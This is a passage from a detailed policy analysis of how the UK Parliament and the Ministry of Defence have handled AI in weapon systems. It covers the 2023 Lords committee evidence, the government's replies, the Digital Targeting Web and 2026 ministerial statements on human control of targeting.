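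*The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (Ministry of Defence, 2024) explains more fully what the ministry means by "context" and "human involvement". The context includes the system's purpose, its surroundings, the threat and the risk that the system does not behave as intended. A fast air-defence system or a battle at sea might therefore justify more autonomy than an operation in a city. Human involvement occurs whenever qualified people use their judgement to influence, direct or limit a system, at any time in its life.

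For the launcher drone, that would include the engineer who chose the training pictures but never sees the vehicle the drone is about to hit. The policy has no test for when such involvement is enough and when someone must also approve the strike.

Witnesses before the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee disagreed about the value of the phrase. Christian Enemark, who teaches international relations at Southampton, called the policy a good start and thought the phrase might catch on once its meaning had been worked out. Taniel Yusef, a visiting researcher at Cambridge who also works with the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, asked which contexts the ministry had in mind, who would decide what was appropriate, and how anyone would measure or verify it. She preferred "meaningful human control".

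### The committee and its evidence

According to Computer Weekly, the House of Lords set up the new committee on 31 January 2023 to consider the use of AI in weapon systems. Its chair, Lord Lisvane, had been clerk of the Commons Defence Committee in the 1980s. The members included a former defence secretary (Lord Browne), a former defence minister (Lord Hamilton), a former head of the armed forces (Lord Houghton), the Bishop of Coventry, and Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the 2018 inquiry.

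Drone Wars' *Proceed with caution* (2023) counts 35 witnesses and nearly 70 written submissions. It also reports that campaigners criticised the committee's membership. Several members had outside interests. Houghton declared that he chaired or advised six defence and security businesses that used AI, and Browne worked for several organisations that promote arms control.

The committee held public sessions from March to September 2023 and also visited Cambridge and Scotland, according to UK Parliament's *AI in weapon systems*. Its witnesses on ethics and human rights included Mariarosaria Taddeo of the Oxford Internet Institute, Alexander Blanchard of the Alan Turing Institute and Verity Coyle of Amnesty International. James Cartlidge, the minister for defence procurement, appeared in the thirteenth session with a general and a senior civil servant.

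### Engineers on what control means

Three engineers gave evidence to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee in May. Hamilton told them that human control of an autonomous weapon sounded like a contradiction in terms. He suggested making a commander responsible for the whole system, with the power to withdraw it if it went wrong. Muffy Calder, a computer scientist at Glasgow, replied that autonomy comes in degrees. She wanted to know where the AI was in the system, because AI that runs the air conditioning is much less worrying than AI that fires the weapon.

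Gopal Ramchurn, a professor of AI at Southampton, doubted that people could control anything at machine speed. He called it irresponsible to make them decide alongside software that reacts in less than a second. People also get tired and come to rely on a system that handles the easy cases, so they are unprepared for the dangerous ones.

Jurriaan van Diggelen, of the Dutch research organisation TNO, proposed that the human make the decision earlier, which he called "prior control". The operator thinks through what might happen, tells the machine what to do in each case and then lets it act. An officer might instruct the launcher drone to abandon its attack if a bus comes within 200 metres. Van Diggelen would leave every morally important decision to a person, either during the attack or through instructions like these.

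Browne objected that the committee had repeatedly heard that such software could behave differently in apparently identical circumstances. He doubted that anyone could train it to respond dependably, the way an army trains a soldier. Ramchurn agreed that a machine might fail to recognise its situation, or might recognise it and still do something unexpected. Van Diggelen proposed deploying AI only for well-defined tasks on which it had passed tests, and not using it if people found its behaviour very unpredictable.

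That answer works for the bus if the officer thought of buses and the drone can recognise one. It doesn't work for events that nobody imagined, and van Diggelen himself pointed out that an enemy will try to create them.

The engineers' evidence also conflicted with that of Laura Nolan, a software engineer who had left Google over Project Maven. Van Diggelen thought designers could reduce over-reliance by having the machine report when it was uncertain, so that people would gradually learn when to trust it. Nolan told the committee in June that researchers still didn't know how to get rid of automation bias and probably never would. The week before, she had introduced a bug into her own code by accepting a bad suggestion from ChatGPT. She thought people were very poor at supervising machines that are usually right, and wanted to keep them actively involved in the task instead.

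Nolan also described a training flight on which a navy pilot selected a dummy missile and fired. A simple automatic function detected that the chosen tube was blocked, switched to another and launched a live missile. The function worked as its designers intended, but they had not allowed for exercises. The pilot had consciously decided to fire but did not control which missile was launched.

Hamilton suspected that only a war would show whether such systems worked. Calder agreed that nobody fully knows how any system will behave until people use it in the real world. Charles Ovink, an official at the UN's disarmament office, had already told the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee that it wasn't clear anyone had a proven way to test systems that can give different results when the same test is repeated. Ramchurn added that existing tests overlook the people operating the systems.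 He blamed human error for crashes of Watchkeeper, a British Army drone, and said that the programme's testing could not account for unpredictable operators.

### Lawyers and ethicists on proportionality

The committee heard several conflicting answers on whether software could judge proportionality. Lubell said that software could already estimate the civilian harm from an attack but could not weigh it against the military advantage. He saw this as a limit of the technology rather than a gap in the law, since it is already illegal to use a machine for a judgement it can't make.

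Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, argued that the law governs how an attacker decides as well as the outcome of the attack. A commander who weighs the expected harm in good faith, as a reasonable commander would, may act lawfully even if more civilians die than anyone expected. She concluded that the law requires a process of human reasoning that nobody can outsource. Her view rules out software ever making the judgement lawfully, whereas on Lubell's view better software could one day do so.

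Enemark went further and called the idea of a machine judging proportionality "philosophical nonsense, arguably". Houghton replied that other experts thought a silicon chip could do anything a person could, and that armies should hand over such judgements only once somebody had proved that this worked. Enemark said nobody could prove it because it was impossible. Houghton answered that, in that case, the situation Enemark feared would never arise, and there was no reason not to proceed cautiously.

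Houghton's answer is sound only if armies wait for proof. A force that mistook good test scores for proof would hand over the judgement anyway, which is presumably what worried Enemark.

Browne then asked the witnesses to set the philosophy aside and say whether algorithms could make the judgement. Nolan said that a weapon in the field could not, because a target's military value depends on the wider campaign, which only the commander knows about. His objection is a good reason not to leave the whole judgement to a drone that has lost its communications link, but it concerns the drone's information, not software's ability to calculate. A commander could supply a value before launch, as Michael Schmitt proposed in 2013.

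Yusef also answered no, because nobody can know how an AI model will pursue its goal until it has done so. She explained that image software sorts pixels into whichever category scores highest, and described a program that had labelled a cat as a dog. She feared that after a mistaken strike, officers would cite the calculation as evidence that the dead civilians had been in a military base. Her example was about recognising a target, but Browne had asked about weighing civilian deaths against military gain.

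### Whether refusing to delegate could be wrong

The strongest support for autonomy came from Keith Dear, a former military intelligence officer who worked for the technology company Fujitsu and was speaking for himself. He told the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee in April that the armed forces should measure how often people make mistakes in particular scenarios, then test machines in the same scenarios. If the machines wrongly attacked fewer people and missed fewer real targets, he thought it would be unethical not to give them the authority to decide. He imagined a bereaved parent suing the ministry for leaving a decision to a soldier.

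Courtney Bowman of Palantir disagreed with him. He said that machines may be very good at quantitative assessments and recommendations, but that value judgements belong to human moral agents and nobody knows how to program such judgements. This position suited Palantir, which sells software that recommends targets to people.

Dear's proposed comparison would provide the kind of evidence this debate most lacks, but it would settle less than he suggested. It could show whether a machine distinguishes launchers from lorries better than a soldier does, but not whether destroying a launcher is worth two civilian lives, because there is no agreed right answer to score the machine against.

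Ovink said that nobody had yet demonstrated the gains in accuracy that supporters of these weapons claim. Hinds complained that supporters compare a bad human decision with a hypothetically good machine one. But Daragh Murray, a lawyer at Queen Mary University of London, saw no reason why a well-designed system couldn't do better in some situations, such as identifying a tank or stopping a rocket.

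Lubell pointed out that more accurate weapons don't necessarily mean fewer deaths. Precision weapons have let armed forces carry out strikes that would previously have been illegal because they would have killed too many civilians. If a new weapon halved the deaths per strike but tripled the number of lawful strikes, and armed forces carried them all out, total deaths would rise by half.

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, expected advances in technology to determine much of how far people kept control, whatever anyone preferred. He described meaningful human control as "the last trench-line" in a long retreat from keeping people in the loop, because nobody could control each decision in a swarm of 10,000 drones. Clement-Jones asked whether someone could draw up a simple guide to when such control was appropriate. Payne was sceptical, because people reserve the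 right to change their minds in a war.

Houghton lost patience with the witnesses in June. He told Enemark, Nolan and Yusef that the committee wanted to make progress but witnesses kept adding complexity. He asked them to agree that Britain should "proceed with caution", provided that the armed forces never used a weapon whose autonomous behaviour people could not understand or predict, and kept every weapon they did use under meaningful human control.

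All three broadly favoured caution but drew different conclusions from it. Enemark thought caution could be a military advantage because it prevents accidents that kill a force's own soldiers. Nolan wanted to use autonomy only where it brought a real benefit. For instance, a commander facing a column of tanks might rather wait until it entered a ravine than let a drone attack at once. Yusef thought caution required a treaty. Five months later, the committee titled its report *Proceed with Caution*.

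### The recommendations and the government's answers

The committee published its report on 1 December 2023. It contains 36 conclusions and recommendations, according to the UK government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee*. The committee agreed with the government's aim of being ambitious, safe and responsible but found that "aspiration has not lived up to reality", according to UK Parliament's summary of the report, *Aspiration vs reality* (2023). The government replied on 21 February 2024 (Technology's Legal Edge, *Building a smarter smartbomb*, 2024).

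| What the committee recommended | What the government answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt working definitions of "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons | It did not intend to adopt any definition "at this time" | Declined |
| Build human control into every stage of a weapon's life, above all selecting and attacking targets | Its existing policy already did this | Restated policy |
| Train operators well enough to override the system | Agreed, though operators need less technical knowledge than engineers | Accepted |
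| Show Parliament an effective system of weapons reviews, with thresholds for a new review | Described the present system and gave no thresholds | Restated policy |
| Lead the world towards a ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications | Promised human political control of British nuclear weapons and encouraged others to do the same | Did not take up the ban |
| Lead efforts to agree an international instrument quickly | Existing law was effective, and Britain would stay active in Geneva | Restated policy |
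| Give Parliament the time and information to examine policy | Pointed to its evidence and private briefings | Restated policy |
| Publish yearly spending on military AI | Said that the figure was very hard to calculate | No commitment |
| Publish the ethics panel's membership, terms and minutes | Promised to do so shortly | Accepted |

The committee proposed calling a weapon fully autonomous if, once activated, it can identify, select and engage targets with lethal force without further intervention by an operator. A partially autonomous weapon would have varying degrees of autonomy in functions such as identifying, classifying, intercepting and engaging. The wording for fully autonomous weapons resembles the description that the Geneva group, including Britain, adopted by consensus in 2026.

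The government objected mainly on political grounds. It said that people in the debate tended to treat any official definition as the starting point for a ban, which would threaten British interests while Russia was at war in Ukraine. It also objected that the definition depended on what a weapon could do, so a gun whose automatic mode the navy had locked off might still count as autonomous, and a ban could cover it.

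The first objection is weak. The United States has defined autonomous weapons since 2012 and permits them. Palantir, a supplier with no obvious interest in a ban, recommended the American definition to the committee. As Enemark told the peers, Britain had also just endorsed draft articles in Geneva that described these weapons in language like that of the United States and the ICRC. The second objection identifies a real difficulty, but a government can address it by regulating how people use a weapon rather than by refusing to define it.

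The committee's wording also had a weakness, because even a ship's gun supervised by its crew would count as "fully" autonomous. Hinds had warned that this term encourages people to think of science fiction.

The committee asked the government to commit to "meaningful human control" in every AI-enabled autonomous weapon that Britain deploys. The government replied that it already ensured this through context-appropriate human involvement. By treating the two phrases as equivalent, it could accept the recommendation without changing anything. Article 36 had originally asked for control over individual attacks, whereas the government's version could consist of decisions people made long before any attack.

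Cartlidge told the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee that, to buy equipment faster, the ministry would accept something perhaps 70% complete and keep improving it in service. The thresholds for a new legal review matter more when weapons keep changing in this way. The government said only that a new review would be appropriate after "material changes", and that its review process would have to adapt to weapons that learn.

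The reviewers also need staff who can question a manufacturer's claims. Paul Lincoln, the ministry's second permanent secretary, told the committee that AI specialists at the ministry might earn half a private-sector salary or less. The peers recommended new pay scales or secondments from industry. The government said it was exploring more flexible allowances but conceded that it might not be able to compete on pay.

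The committee worried that AI in nuclear weapons systems would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, that an enemy could hack it or tamper with its training data, and that people would mistake its statistical guesses for facts. The government promised to keep political control in human hands "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". That promise allows AI inside those systems as long as a person makes the final decision, so it doesn't address the danger that the person acts on a false warning. The committee's position had a similar gap. Lisvane told Army Technology that handing political and military decisions in a crisis to AI was unacceptable, but he accepted that AI-enabled intelligence might inform them.

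The peers wanted a quick international agreement to prohibit weapons unable to comply with the law, but left open whether it should be binding. Their witnesses had disagreed about whether new law was needed. Lubell warned that asking for new law would amount to admitting a gap that others could exploit for years. Browne told him that Parliament had made the mistake of waiting to legislate on the internet and was now spending months catching up through the Online Safety Bill. Hinds said that nearly ten years of talks in Geneva had shown that states disagree about what the existing law requires, but the government sided with Lubell.

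The committee insisted that ministers must not use secrecy to avoid accountability. The government promised continued engagement but offered Parliament no new role. It added that the ministry does not normally consult the general public, which confirmed Browne's complaint in May that nobody had asked the public whether they wanted these weapons. The government's promise to publish the ethics panel's papers was a small but real concession.

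### The debate of 19 April 2024

Peers debated the report about two weeks after +972 Magazine published its article on Lavender. Lisvane raised AI targeting in Gaza in his opening speech and argued that the use of AI in weapons needs democratic endorsement (Parallel Parliament, 2024).

Browne returned to the definition of "autonomous" in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024), complaining that the government apparently relied on NATO's version, which leaves words such as "goals", "unpredictable" and "parameters" undefined. He reminded the minister that Stuart Russell had told the committee that this imprecision was damaging cooperation between governments. Earl Attlee supported the ministry, arguing that a definition might exclude weapons that nobody had foreseen.

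Attlee nevertheless opposed full autonomy. In his example, recorded by Parallel Parliament, an officer with the final say over a drone's targets has read an intelligence summary suggesting that the enemy's forces may be losing cohesion. The officer might therefore hold fire on soldiers who seem ready to give up, but a drone programmed the day before would attack them.

Parallel Parliament records that Houghton criticised some of the witnesses as "technical doom-mongers" and that Viscount Waverley said proceeding with caution was "for an ideal world", not one with war on the horizon. Clement-Jones, by contrast, said that the 2022 policy acknowledged a line machines should not cross in combat decisions but gave too little detail about where it was, and that Britain had still not endorsed any limits on the use of autonomous weapons. Holmes, in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee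 Report*, called for legislation on AI in general and on these weapons in particular.

### What the committee meant by human control

The committee used "human control" to mean control exercised throughout a weapon's life, from design to deployment. It listed factors that affect whether control is sufficient, such as the system's complexity and transparency, the operator's training, and where and for how long the weapon operates. It accepted that setting a minimum level of control was difficult and told the ministry to work on it, but proposed no minimum in its own recommendations.

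On this account, the launcher drone might be acceptable with nobody in the loop if people had tested it and set limits before launch. But the committee also said that control matters most when a weapon selects and attacks targets, and it wanted operators to have the "confidence and capacity" to override the system, which they can't do if the drone's link is jammed. The committee didn't say in its recommendations on control whether such a drone is unacceptable or whether careful limits before launch can make up for the lost link.

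The committee called for human moral agency and compliance with the law, but this did not settle whether better software could ever judge proportionality lawfully. Lubell and Hinds disagreed on that question, and the committee's position is compatible with either view.

Enemark and Yusef raised another subject outside the law of war when they pointed out that police and border forces might also use autonomous weapons. The committee's remit was wide enough to include this, but its recommendations deal mainly with armed conflict.

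### Where decision-support systems fitted in

In the first session, Lord Fairfax asked whether software that recommends a target for a person to accept or reject would fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. Lubell didn't answer directly, but said one difficulty was whether the person would automatically trust the system. He and Murray were more concerned about AI that identifies targets for ordinary weapons than about weapons that attack by themselves. In Murray's example, software picks out a target from intelligence and a normal fighter jet bombs it. Hinds kept to the ICRC's distinction between such software and autonomous weapons.

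A week later, Yasmin Afina of Chatham House urged the peers to consider software used throughout the targeting process as well as weapons. When Lord Grocott asked for a tangible example of an existing autonomous weapon, she mentioned reports that Palantir's technology was helping to select targets in Ukraine. Lisvane said that the committee knew about such developments and asked for an example of hardware. Vincent Boulanin of SIPRI then named Phalanx and Harpy.

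Lisvane was only keeping the witnesses to Grocott's question, but the main recommendations have the same emphasis. They deal with defining, controlling and reviewing autonomous weapons and training their operators. The proposed definition of a partially autonomous weapon includes identification and classification, so it might cover some targeting software. However, it applies to "weapon systems", and it's unclear whether that includes a database in a headquarters. Some of the evidence supported a broader approach. Enemark warned in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)* that handing more of a weapon's functions to AI could reduce human control to an unacceptable level, even if people kept some of those functions.

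A British version of Lavender would therefore have raised few difficulties under the rule on human involvement, which covers weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Lavender did not attack targets itself, and an officer authorised each bombing. The ministry's ethical principles and the law of war would still have applied. But neither the committee's main recommendations nor the government's answers specified how long an officer should spend on each name, what separate evidence they should see or how many of the software's mistakes they should be able to catch.

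In its reply, the government did mention one such system, machine-learning software that British soldiers tried out in Estonia in 2021 to process complex data and speed up their planning and decisions. The Ministry of Defence cited the exercise as a good example of involving soldiers early in development but did not explain how the soldiers had checked the software's output. Clement-Jones brought up Lavender in the April debate, as Parallel Parliament shows, but the committee had already finished its work and could only leave the subject to later inquiries.

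## Parliament and British policy since the Lords report

The Lords committee finished its work before +972 Magazine described Lavender, so it left the question of how officers should check targets recommended by software to later inquiries. The Ministry of Defence has since begun to connect all the armed forces through this kind of software. Over the same period, Parliament's work on military AI has mostly concerned how to adopt it faster.

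### What MPs left to the Lords

The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025) says the ministry too often treats AI as a novelty. It urges the ministry to get used to taking risks, developing quickly and buying from small companies. The MPs recognised that AI in weapons raises ethical questions but did not examine them. A sub-committee had begun the inquiry in the previous Parliament and agreed not to repeat the Lords' work, so it invited no evidence on whether forces could use lethal AI safely and accountably. After the July 2024 election, the new committee took over the evidence and kept to that decision.

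Avoiding duplication made sense, since the Lords had just heard 35 witnesses. But the Lords' hearings ended in September 2023, and the sub-committee held its own in February and March 2024, weeks before the Lavender article appeared. The MPs published their report nine months after the article. The two committees said a great deal about autonomous weapons and about buying AI, but very little about what an officer needs in order to reject a bad recommendation.

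The two subjects are also hard to separate. The MPs seem to have meant mainly commercial and technical risks, such as backing a small company whose product may fail. But faster development also means more software updates, and each update can change how reliably a system distinguishes a missile launcher from a grain lorry. Because the MPs had heard no evidence on lethal force, they were badly placed to judge what pace of development would be too fast.

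The All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI (APPG AI), an informal group of MPs and peers, took a similar line. It met in September 2025, and its *AI in Military and Defence* (2026) describes the question before Parliament as whether Britain can industrialise its innovations fast enough to protect its sovereignty, its alliances and the credibility of its deterrent.

### What the Digital Targeting Web does

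The ministry's largest project of this kind comes from the 2025 Strategic Defence Review, which three outside reviewers produced for the government. They recommended a Digital Targeting Web by 2027, with a first usable version in 2026, and the government agreed. POST, Parliament's science and technology office, describes the web as a series of connected systems in which "sensors" detect something, "deciders" work out what it is and what to do, and "effectors" act.

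General Sir Richard Barrons, one of the reviewers, told MPs in July 2026 that the web takes in information from satellites, aircraft, drones, ships, vehicles, mobile phones and databases. He said that AI combines the information, ranks the targets and allocates them to weapons, which may include cyber-attacks, and that "clever people" supervise the process. He regretted the name, because the web would also help forces to manoeuvre, supply themselves and train.

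POST gives two hypothetical examples of how people might be involved. In one, a warship detects drones approaching a British base and destroys some of them. Data on the rest goes automatically to a headquarters, where humans in the loop confirm the threat and order an RAF jet to shoot the drones down.

The other example is less clear. A ground radar detects a suspected enemy tank, and the system tells a commander that a reconnaissance drone is nearby. The drone confirms the tank's position, and the system matches the tank to the best weapon in the area, which could be artillery, another tank or an armed drone. The example ends before anyone orders a strike. Presumably the commander gives the order, but by then software has proposed both the target and the weapon. The drone has also confirmed only the object's position. This second look would protect the driver of a grain lorry mistaken for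 a tank only if someone used the drone's pictures to check what the object was.

POST calls the web a decision-support system, which would put it outside British policy on weapons that identify, select and attack targets. But if the web assigns a target to a drone that can complete the attack alone, the two together might meet the definition that Britain accepted in Geneva, which covers technologies "operating together".

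The army's contribution is Project Asgard, which is meant to help soldiers find and strike targets much further away. Soldiers tried a prototype during a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025. In January 2026 the ministry named 26 companies that will develop Asgard's software over four years, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* (2026). They include the military AI firms Anduril and Helsing, as well as BT and Deloitte. The contracts focus on the "Decide" stage between spotting a target and striking it, when a person would have to notice a mistake.

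The software that speeds up targeting could also show a commander that a school is next to the target, so critics who told Computer Weekly that faster targeting will inevitably kill more civilians overstate their case. But the government wants a tenfold increase in lethality within ten years. If that meant ten times as many strikes, the share that hit the wrong target would have to fall by 90% to keep the number of mistakes level.

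The ministry's published aims don't include a figure for mistakes. RUSI's *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web*, a 2025 commentary from a London defence think tank, reports that officials described their objective simply as more "targeting scale, pace and precision by 2030". The missiles that struck the school in Minab were precise, and they were part of a large, fast campaign. RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, published in November 2026, adds accuracy to the list, though accuracy could mean choosing the right target or only hitting the chosen one. It finds significant progress and strong foundations, and recommends that the ministry publish the web's technical standards and test the whole system at a realistic scale.

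Nobody has full command of the web either. According to the 2025 commentary, the Cyber and Specialist Operations Command is responsible for results but has limited authority to compel the navy, army and air force, while the National Armaments Director's staff deliver the technology. If a British officer approved a strike based on an out-of-date record, each of these organisations could plausibly say that checking the data was another's job, much as Centcom and Palantir each did after Minab.

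### Two sessions of the Defence Committee

The House of Commons Defence Committee had two good opportunities in 2026 to ask how people would control such a system. Its *Oral evidence* (2026) records Edward Stringer, a retired air marshal, saying on 3 February that Britain's legal codes promise "There will always be a man in the loop". He wanted people to rethink that promise as carefully as the defence official Michael Quinlan had thought through nuclear deterrence. Being cautious "makes us feel good", he said, but a force that loses its offensive spirit cannot deter anyone.

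British policy requires context-appropriate human involvement, which is a much looser standard than a man in the loop, and the law of war doesn't mention a loop. No MP corrected him or asked what he would put in place of a man in the loop. The committee moved on to AI that builds AI, and then to the lessons of Ukraine.

Keith Dear, who had told the Lords in 2023 that it could be unethical not to let a better machine decide, also gave evidence. He now ran a technology company that hoped to sell to the ministry. He said AI's ability to complete long tasks was doubling every four months, and that anyone planning for crewed or partly crewed systems in 2030 was betting against that trend. Mike Martin, a Liberal Democrat MP, asked whether AI might one day study an enemy's weapons, design a counter, have it 3D-printed and then operate it from the cloud with no humans involved. Dear said yes. They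 then discussed whether the ministry would believe this, but not who would authorise the attacks.

Dear is probably right about the trend, and the ministry would be foolish to plan for the AI of 2023. But greater ability does not solve the problem of control. A model that can do a year's work in an afternoon will still recommend bombing a school if every record it can access lists the school as a barracks.

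The historian Sir Hew Strachan argued that armed forces must be able to fight in ways that are both legally defensible and effective, and gave the ban on anti-personnel mines as an example of these requirements conflicting. He said Russia's neighbours now recognise that they would need mines to defend themselves. If Britain signed a treaty promising never to use some kind of autonomous weapon, that promise could become similarly hard to keep in a war, which is a reason to keep such a ban narrow.

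The second opportunity came on 7 July, when the committee questioned the reviewers about the government's new Defence Investment Plan. In the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Barrons praised the plan's direction. He said the American campaign in Iran, which hit 1,000 targets a day, showed such a web at work, and that Britain knew it had to go the same way. Minab was on the target list for the campaign's first day. Ian Roome, the MP who had put the question, then asked about the web's role in future warfare. Barrons described how it works, and the chair moved the session on because time was short.

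Barrons wants speed because the then prime minister, Keir Starmer, had said that Russia could attack NATO by 2030. That is a serious reason, but it didn't apply in Iran, where the attacker chose when to start the war. A British force under Russian missile attack couldn't choose when to respond to launchers that were already firing, but it would have had years of peace in which to check its list of buildings.

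### Whether the ministry would remove the human

In March 2026, soon after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, an MP or peer asked whether the armed forces could legally require AI companies under contract to carry out fully autonomous lethal operations. Pollard (2026), a defence minister, replied in *Armed Forces* on 23 April that the ministry does not compel companies outside their contracts and that it "explicitly rules out" developing or using autonomous capabilities that operate without context-appropriate human involvement.

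Five weeks later Al Carns, the armed forces minister, seemed to say the opposite. He told the Financial Times that Britain must be able to remove the human from the process when necessary, because its adversaries will not accept the same limits. Oikonomikos Tachydromos, a Greek newspaper that summarised the interview, reports that he had exceptional cases in mind. Carns pointed out that some British missile systems can already find and attack targets with limited human intervention, and insisted that he was not departing from government policy.

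Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) describes British officials as considering whether to lift a requirement that humans always choose targets. The 2022 policy contains no such requirement, because the human involvement it calls for can occur at any time in a system's life, including before launch.

On that reading, Pollard and Carns agree. Carns would remove the operator from the attack itself, and Pollard rules out only weapons in which no person has played an appropriate part at any stage. A later answer by Pollard supports this. UA.News reports that after the Geneva conference in November, he told Parliament that autonomous weapons can help forces to operate in "contested and access-denied environments" and that Britain will seek to use them responsibly. Jamming often cuts the operator's link in such places, so much of the human involvement would have to come before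 launch.

The two ministers' statements are therefore consistent, but only because "involvement" is such a broad term. The policy does not guarantee that a person will approve each attack or even be able to stop it, though a member of the public who read Pollard's April answer would probably assume that it does.

The lack of an official definition adds to the confusion. POST tells MPs that Britain does not currently use lethal autonomous weapons that act without human interference. Carns describes missiles that come close to acting without it, and Pollard says Britain wants autonomous weapons. All three may be right under different definitions, as were the two allies Noam Lubell described to the Lords.

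Some opinion outside government has moved towards Carns's position. Sir David Omand, a former head of the intelligence agency GCHQ, chaired a University of Birmingham commission that doubted in 2014 whether autonomous weapons could ever distinguish civilians or judge proportionality. He has now told the Guardian, according to a Russian summary on Mail.ru, that AI could apply the moral rules that human drone operators already follow, with people keeping some form of control. He wants engineers to start building those rules in now so that future weapons have them. He cites the pace of war and the progress of AI as reasons for his change of mind, rather than tests showing that software applies such rules reliably.

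The head of the RAF, Sir Harv Smyth, took a more cautious position in the Telegraph in November. He expects the next British fighter to be the last with a pilot, and wants machines to take on the most dangerous tasks. But he wrote that AI should strengthen human judgement without replacing responsibility for military decisions, according to the Bulgarian site Vesti.bg. Keeping commanders responsible does not ensure human control, however, since a commander can be fully responsible for a drone that nobody can call back.

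### "Autonomous by default, human by exception"

In November 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit newsroom in London, obtained slides that describe targeting as "autonomous by default, human by exception". Carns had described roughly the reverse, with people normally in the process and removed in exceptional cases. The ministry still says publicly that humans must remain responsible for decisions on the use of force and that weapons which select and attack targets need human involvement.

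Whether the slides contradict that line depends on what "targeting" covers. Soldiers use the word to cover gathering intelligence, ranking targets and assessing damage, as well as firing.

| What runs by default | What happens to the vehicle | Fit with stated policy |
|---|---|---|
| Moving and sorting information | Software sends a drone to look, ranks the vehicle and proposes a weapon, and an officer approves or refuses the strike | Consistent |
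| The whole attack, under supervision | The strike goes ahead unless an officer stops it | Defensible for a ship under missile attack, doubtful near civilians |
| The whole attack, unless the software reports doubt | Nobody looks at the vehicle if the software is confident | Consistent only if design and planning count as enough involvement |

The top row gives the most innocent explanation, which may be the right one. Nobody needs to approve each message between a radar and a headquarters, and an officer who no longer copies coordinates by hand has more time to study the situation. But if that is all the slogan means, it is very misleading.

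The other two readings are hard to reconcile with a policy that depends on context, because a general default sets the level of human involvement before anyone has looked at the circumstances of an attack. The ministry could avoid this by setting a separate default for each situation, such as automatic fire for missile defence at sea and individual approval for any strike in a town.

In practice, reviewing only the exceptions can also let more errors through. In the earlier example of 1,000 targets, 50 of them wrong, reviewers with separate evidence let 20 errors through. Suppose, with figures that are also invented, that the software now refers only the 100 nominations it rates least certain, and that these include 20 of the 50 errors. The ten review teams would have 144 minutes for each target instead of 14.4. But even if they caught every error they saw, 30 wrong targets would go through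 without anyone looking at them.

Those 30 would be the errors to which the software assigned high confidence. The Minab school was probably that kind of error, so a system that flagged cases for human review only when its confidence was low might never have flagged the school.

The arrangement would work better if officers, rather than the software, defined the exceptions. They could require human review of every building, every target in a populated area and every record with no recent picture, whatever the confidence score. They could also review a random sample of the remaining targets to estimate how many mistakes were getting through. These reviews would take time, and under heavy attack a commander might have to suspend them for incoming missiles. The slogan would then describe something close to the present policy.

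### The prime minister, the human rights committee and the ethics panel

The wording on human involvement stayed the same through several changes of minister. Over the summer of 2026, Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister, and John Healey resigned as defence secretary. Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) records that Dan Jarvis succeeded Healey and that Wes Streeting soon replaced Jarvis.

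On 30 November Burnham called on other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office published the call under the title *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and said that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks.

If "always" applies to weapons, it goes further than the ministry's policy and is hard to reconcile with Carns's exceptional cases. Burnham could reconcile them as the ministry does, by treating design and planning as control. But other governments could then sign the agreement without limiting what they build, since people also design and launch the Russian drones that search for their own targets.

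The government was meanwhile expanding its military use of AI. In August Burnham signed the agreement that gives Britain access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs to train its systems, and in September he announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy, according to War on the Rocks. The investment plan allocates more than $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030. The head of the armed forces had already announced a Rapid AI Delivery Task Force in the *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week* (2026). In the same speech, he admitted to a slight, secret hope that AI's exponential growth will reach a limit, as some expect. This expansion is compatible with Burnham's call for more control over AI, but it means that British forces will soon have to show what that control consists of.

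In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights came closer to addressing the problem, apparently without having weapons in mind. UK Parliament's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* describes the inquiry's broad subject as the regulation needed to protect human rights when people develop and use AI. The committee called for an AI bill, a single regulator, and advance approval for systems with a high risk of harming human rights. It added that the "mere presence of a ‘human in the loop’" is not enough to count as meaningful human involvement.

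That sentence concerns automated decisions under data-protection law. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, mentions neither weapons nor the armed forces. The principle fits Lavender very well, but nothing in the announcement would oblige the ministry to apply it. If Parliament wrote the principle only into data-protection law, someone refused a loan by a bank's software would have a clearer right to a proper human review than someone on a target list. An AI bill may not come soon in any case. According to Business Quarter, Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first.

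The ministry has also replaced the ethics panel that advised it on military AI. MPs and peers should ask the new body for the openness that the ministry promised the Lords about the old one, because Parliament cannot tell whether the ministry takes advice given in private.

### What Parliament can see and compel

MPs and peers can question ministers, but ministers choose how to answer. In June 2025 an MP asked in the Commons what specific measures the government was taking to prevent harm from autonomous weapons. According to Hansard, Pollard, then armed forces minister, replied that Britain would follow the law and its own values and was taking part in talks at the UN and elsewhere. His written answer of April 2026 took 44 days and did not say what counts as "context-appropriate".

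Select committees have more power. They can summon officials and company executives and demand documents. A Commons committee cannot formally order a minister to appear, but ministers usually come anyway. The full House of Commons can vote to demand papers from the government, but a government with a majority can normally defeat the motion. Committees can also hear evidence in private, as the Defence Committee did with Stringer before its February session.

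Parliament's power over spending gives it limited control over military AI, because MPs approve the ministry's spending in large blocks and can't easily refuse to pay for one piece of targeting software. They also get less detail about spending than they used to. The Defence Committee's chair, Tanmanjeet Singh Dhesi, complained in July that the new investment plan has no full ten-year spending profile and doesn't separate the cost of buying equipment from the cost of supporting it. The ministry used to publish such details every year.

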